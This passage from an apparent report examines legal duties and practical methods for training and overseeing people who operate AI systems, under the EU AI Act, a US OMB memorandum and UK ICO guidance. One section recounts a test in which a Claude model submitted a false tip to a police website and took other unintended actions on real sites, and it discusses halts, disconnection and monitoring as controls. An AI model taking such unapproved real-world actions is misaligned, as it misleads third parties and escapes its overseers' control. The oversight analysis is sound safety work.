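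In one of their pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where screen recordings confirmed that participants complied. A manager who wants junior staff to learn a tool without AI should therefore expect a written instruction to fail fairly often. Asking staff to explain the code they submit would be easier to enforce and would reward the habits at the top of the table, though this trial did not test that rule.

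### A false tip to the police

During an automated test, there may be no one at the screen to approve or interrupt the model's actions. In a test at Anthropic on 18 July 2026, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

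Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. A list of prohibited actions covers only what its writers think of, and written policies for staff have the same weakness.

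Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the tip and other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

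The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, rather than telling its staff to watch more carefully. Access was to stay off until the company could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it also began changing how it trains its models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had already moved teams to security work after more serious security incidents that summer, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous job.

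### Disconnection, halts and reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff and release to customers, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. Training takes place without an internet connection. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

How much a fast halt helps depends on what happens before anyone gives the order:

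**time an unwanted activity continues = time to notice it + time to decide + time to stop the job**

The 35-second limit applies only to the last term. In Philadelphia the first term was far larger, and the model needed only a moment to submit the form, so a halt would have come too late. Halting is more useful against a problem that builds up over minutes or hours, if a monitor raises the alarm. It also spares whoever sees the problem from having to find the one engineer who knows how to stop that job.

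Disconnection would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had been paying attention. Like the Weapon Safe control on Patriot, it changes what happens when people do nothing. Somebody still has to set it up correctly. Axios notes that in one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and allowed internet access. But engineers can test a connection before a job starts, and a program can keep testing it, whereas a person watching for a rare action has to stay alert throughout the job.

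A review before each wider release also relies on people, but it gives them a set time and a specific decision to make. It could become a formality, as the citation check at Sullivan & Cromwell may have done. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a major training run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Even an imperfect safety case, though, gives a reviewer specific claims to check.

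A test without the internet cannot fully show how an agent will behave on the live web, where customers will use it. Partly for that reason, Anthropic's suspension is temporary, and once it ends the company will depend on monitoring again. It could test that monitoring with planted actions, as it tested its paid programmers, and record how long the monitors take to flag each one.

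## Legal duties to train operators in the EU and the US

Penda, Uber and Butler Snow each decided for themselves how to prepare staff to work with AI. The European Union (EU) has legally required employers to prepare their staff since February 2025 under the AI Act, whose requirements are stricter for riskier systems. US federal agencies have a comparable duty under an instruction from the White House budget office.

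### Three articles of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes deployers from providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Its most detailed requirements cover high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of the field they are used in, such as recruitment, education or migration. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that an outside body must assess for safety, such as many medical devices.

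| Article | Who must act | Which systems | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |
| 14 | Providers | High-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 26 | Deployers | High-risk systems | Give oversight to competent, trained and supported people with the authority to act |

A law firm that uses a chatbot for research normally has only the Article 4 duty. A hospital that uses AI in colonoscopies will probably come under Article 26 as well, because such software usually counts as a medical device. The Act exempts purely military AI and leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law.

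In the AI Act, "operator" means a provider, deployer, importer or other business in the supply chain, as the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A doctor or clerk who operates the system is instead one of the "natural persons" to whom the deployer assigns oversight.

### How Article 4 changed

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) notes that the Act gave little detail about what would satisfy this requirement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later published answers to common questions, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* summarises. According to the Commission, employers did not need to issue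 certificates and could keep internal records of training instead. Only asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Even a company that used AI only to write advertisements had to tell its staff about risks such as hallucination.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the duty from employers. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission and national governments would only have encouraged employers to train their staff. The Commission argued that a single duty for every kind of organisation was ineffective and burdened small firms most. The proposal would have kept the training duties for high-risk systems.

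The European Parliament rejected the removal in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026). The amendment is commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and its official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

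| Version of Article 4 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy, as far as they can |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Commission and governments | Encourage providers and deployers to provide sufficient AI literacy |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |

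Law firms disagree about how closely the final wording follows Parliament's version. Cuatrecasas reports that it does so almost word for word, while A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written after the provisional deal, describes the result as less prescriptive. The adopted text, which is what matters for employers, keeps the duty but adds that nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) concludes that the law requires no specific outcome.

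The change is smaller than it looks, because the original wording also required only a best effort. But the word "sufficient" gave authorities a standard, though a vague one. Suppose an employer shows 200 staff an hour-long video, and only 40 of them can spot an invented citation in a test afterwards. Under the original wording, an authority could have argued that this training was not enough. Now the employer can answer that it took a measure and that the law sets no required level.

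The authority could still argue that the video was unsuitable training. Employers must take account of their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which staff will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it. A general video about chatbots would be hard to defend as the only training for officials who use AI to assess asylum claims.

The stricter wording of Article 4 was never tested under enforcement. National Law Review reports that the rules on supervising and enforcing the article were to apply only from 3 August 2026, a week after the new wording replaced the old.

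Penalties for breaching Article 4 mostly depend on national rules. For breaches of Article 26, EU law sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. An employer with a limited budget therefore has a reason to spend it on high-risk systems first. The Commission's AI Office can impose fines on that scale for breaches of Article 4 too, but its powers mainly concern companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, while an ordinary hospital or law firm answers to a national authority.

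### Article 14: systems that people can oversee

Article 14 deals with the machine. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
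- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, as long as the measures suit the risk. A built-in measure such as Patriot's Weapon Safe control works even when the operator is distracted. Instructions cost the provider much less, but they work only if the deployer has the staff and time to follow them.

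Awareness of automation bias is the least promising item on the list. Warnings alone did little in the Berlin experiments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such requirements. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but would have to watch clerks at work or plant errors for them to catch in order to learn whether a tired clerk would press it.

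Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Separate checks guard against what happened at Butler Snow, where each lawyer relied on another to have checked. However, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, even though a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

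### Article 26: people who can do the overseeing

Deployers must give oversight of high-risk systems to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The support requirement matters as much as the training requirement. Uber trained its operators for weeks but left them alone in the car with little supervision. A deployer that did the same with a high-risk system could probably show it had trained its staff but would struggle to show it had supported them.

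The article does not specify how long training should last, whether it should end in a test or how often staff should repeat it. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has practised with the system or has time to check it.

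The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's other duties, which include following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers people, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

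These duties have two weaknesses over long-term use. First, deployers learn about the system largely from its provider, and the 737 MAX showed the danger of a supplier leaving a function out of the manual. Second, the logs begin only when the system is in use and may cover only six months. The Polish researchers needed detection rates from before the AI was introduced, and the Japanese study ran for three years. A hospital that kept only what Article 26 requires could not repeat either study on its own staff.

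### Later dates and older systems

The Digital Omnibus also postponed Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of product safety law. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start dates to depend on when the standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

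Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, the rules do not apply to that model, including units sold later, until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. A private clinic that buys a colonoscopy system in 2029 might therefore have no duty under Article 26 if the same model first went on sale in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

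This makes sense for the provider, who would otherwise have to redesign a finished product, but less for training, because operators can grow complacent or lose skills while the machine stays the same. They have the least reason to expect a failure during a long period without changes.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The main American counterpart to Article 26 is Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies but not private employers. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system that largely determines who receives a benefit would be an example.

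Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, including testing the system before deployment, assessing its impact, monitoring it and giving people a way to appeal. They must also ensure that operators have enough training and assessment to interpret the system's output, act on it and manage its risks. The training should be specific to the system and its use, and operators should repeat it at intervals the agency chooses.

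On paper, OMB's requirement goes further than Article 26 because it mentions assessment and repeated training. It is weaker in that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB does not fine agencies, but an agency that can't meet the minimum practices is supposed to stop using the system for that purpose.

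Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, 20 months before the first EU date. It is unclear how many of their operators had suitable training by then. An auditor could sample cases in which the AI was wrong and compare how often staff corrected it in offices that had completed the training and in offices still waiting for it, since a list of courses would not show whether the training was suitable.

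In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring AI training for federal employees who handle procurement. These employees do not supervise the system, but they can ask a supplier about its failures before the agency signs a contract, when the supplier has the most reason to answer.

### What a course should contain

None of these rules contains a syllabus. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* outlines some topics. It calls on organisations to train staff and partners in managing AI risk, define who does what when people and AI work together, and assess and document operators' proficiency with the system. Each organisation decides the course content.

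The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives more specific advice in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* for staff who review an AI's output before a decision about an individual, such as whether to grant a loan. The table below lists the topics the ICO recommends on the left and suggested exercises, informed by the trials in Berlin, Lahore and Nairobi, on the right.

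| What reviewers should learn | A way to teach or test it |
|---|---|
| How the system works and what its limits are | Old cases from the same workplace, including some that the system got wrong |
| When and why it may mislead, and how often | Practice with failures of each function, with the right answer given straight away |
| How their own expertise should complement it | Cases with facts that never reach the system |
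| How to explain accepting or rejecting its output | Short written reasons, a sample of which a senior colleague reads |

The ICO adds that training works only if reviewers have the authority to override the system and are confident nobody will penalise them for it. Penda's ranking of clinicians by unresolved alerts would have been in tension with that advice. The ICO also recommends refresher training and updating the course as the technology changes.

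Organisations should then check what reviewers do. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they considered each case, the ICO may treat the decisions as fully automated, which brings extra legal duties. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions, but those rules still depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

Acceptance rates can expose the worst cases. If a reviewer handles 40 recommendations a day and the system is wrong in 5% of them, about 40 will be wrong over 20 working days. A reviewer who rejects none has almost certainly let errors through, but one who rejects 40 may have rejected the wrong ones. The ICO suggests a "mystery shopping" exercise, which measures the catch rate directly because the organisation feeds in misleading data that should lead the reviewer to disagree with the AI.

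### Who pays for training, and who gains

One reason for a legal duty to train operators is that the deployer pays for training, but patients or pedestrians suffer when an operator misses an error that training might have prevented. Firms that train their staff well also take on costs that careless competitors avoid. In the Melbourne survey, fewer than half of employees reported any training in AI. A legal duty also gives staff a rule to cite when they raise concerns within the organisation. Uber's trainers were uneasy about putting one person in each car, but they had no such rule.

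Businesses have objected mainly to the vagueness of Article 4. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* describes it as one of the Act's widest-reaching requirements and reports that many organisations found it unnecessarily prescriptive. The industry group EAIF (2025) wanted lawmakers to remove or clarify the article because of "severe uncertainty" about what it covers and how to comply. ACT (2026), another industry group, argued that practical resources and clear guidance can do more than ill-defined duties, especially for small firms without compliance staff.

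Small firms do have a disadvantage. A course that costs €5,000 to design would cost €500 a head in a firm of ten and €5 in a firm of 1,000. Shared materials are the obvious remedy, and the new Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples and governments to help. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a publicly funded German training platform, welcomed the decision to keep the duty and pointed employers to its free courses. The platform stands to benefit from demand for courses, but free courses weaken the objection about cost. ACT itself accepted that EU help should not replace an organisation's own responsibility.

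The size of the burden is also uncertain. The Commission estimated that its proposals would save between €297 million and €433 million, but that figure covers the whole package. It did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates for the wider set of digital reforms as simplistic and one-sided. The mistakes that a course would have prevented are harder to count than the money an employer saves by not running it.

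### Training for the record

A second objection is that a legal duty to train operators produces paperwork. Where internal records are enough to show compliance, the easiest way to comply is to run a short course and keep an attendance list. Sullivan & Cromwell tracked and verified that its lawyers had completed their AI training, but invented citations still reached a judge.

Inspectors could reduce this problem by asking for records of what share of errors planted in routine work the staff caught, and what the deployer did about those who missed them. Article 26 gives an authority some basis for asking, because it requires the people in charge of oversight to have the "necessary competence". Article 4 gives much less, because it no longer requires any individual to reach a particular level. For ordinary office AI, box-ticking may well become the normal form of compliance unless employers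 themselves want more from the training.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that most rely on people to perform oversight tasks they do poorly. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who made predictions with the help of a risk score could not reliably judge how accurate the score was.

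Green argues that oversight rules can therefore do harm. Human oversight reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system. When the system fails, the front-line worker who approved its output takes the blame instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, which fits that pattern, although she had broken a clear rule.

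Whether such a rule does net harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. In a hypothetical example, caseworkers deciding alone make 60 errors in 1,000 cases. An AI system makes 100, and caseworkers who oversee it catch 20, leaving 80. If the agency would have used the AI anyway, the oversight rule prevents 20 errors. If the agency adopted the AI only because the rule made it look safe, the rule leads to 20 more errors than caseworkers would have made alone.

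Supporters of the AI Act can answer that it combines oversight with other safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight at the risks that remain. People also catch some errors, and doctors in the first Lahore trial sometimes did better than the model alone. If nobody has the authority to overrule a system, a person it has wronged has to wait for an appeal.

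Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review and approve that case before the system goes into use. He can argue this while accepting that people sometimes help. Requiring that evidence would have exposed the weakness of step-by-step approval for coding agents, where testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. It would also delay adoption, which does harm when the system is better than the people it would assist.

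His argument is strongest against treating a trained overseer as proof that a system is safe, but it is a weaker reason to drop training, because many deployers will use AI whether or not a rule requires oversight. M-25-21 is partly in line with his proposal. It requires tests and an impact assessment before deployment, but agencies do not need public approval.

### Do the duties make AI use safer?

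No direct evidence yet links any of these duties to fewer errors or injuries. Authorities could not enforce Article 4 until August 2026, and the EU's high-risk duties have not started. M-25-21 set a single deadline for every agency it covers, so there is no obvious comparison group.

The indirect evidence concerns particular kinds of training. Exposing trainees to failures reduced errors in the Berlin experiments, and Penda's clinicians resolved more alerts after coaching began. A legal duty could produce similar gains if it led deployers to use these methods. But deployers can also meet Article 4 with a lecture, and the Berlin results give little reason to expect a lecture to help much.

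Because authorities cannot inspect every employer at once, they could test at low cost whether enforcement changes what operators do. A national authority could choose the first 100 employers to inspect at random from a list of 200. A year later, researchers could plant the same errors in routine work at all 200. If operators at the inspected employers caught more of the errors, that would show that enforcement had an effect. Repeating the test after three years would show whether the effect lasts.
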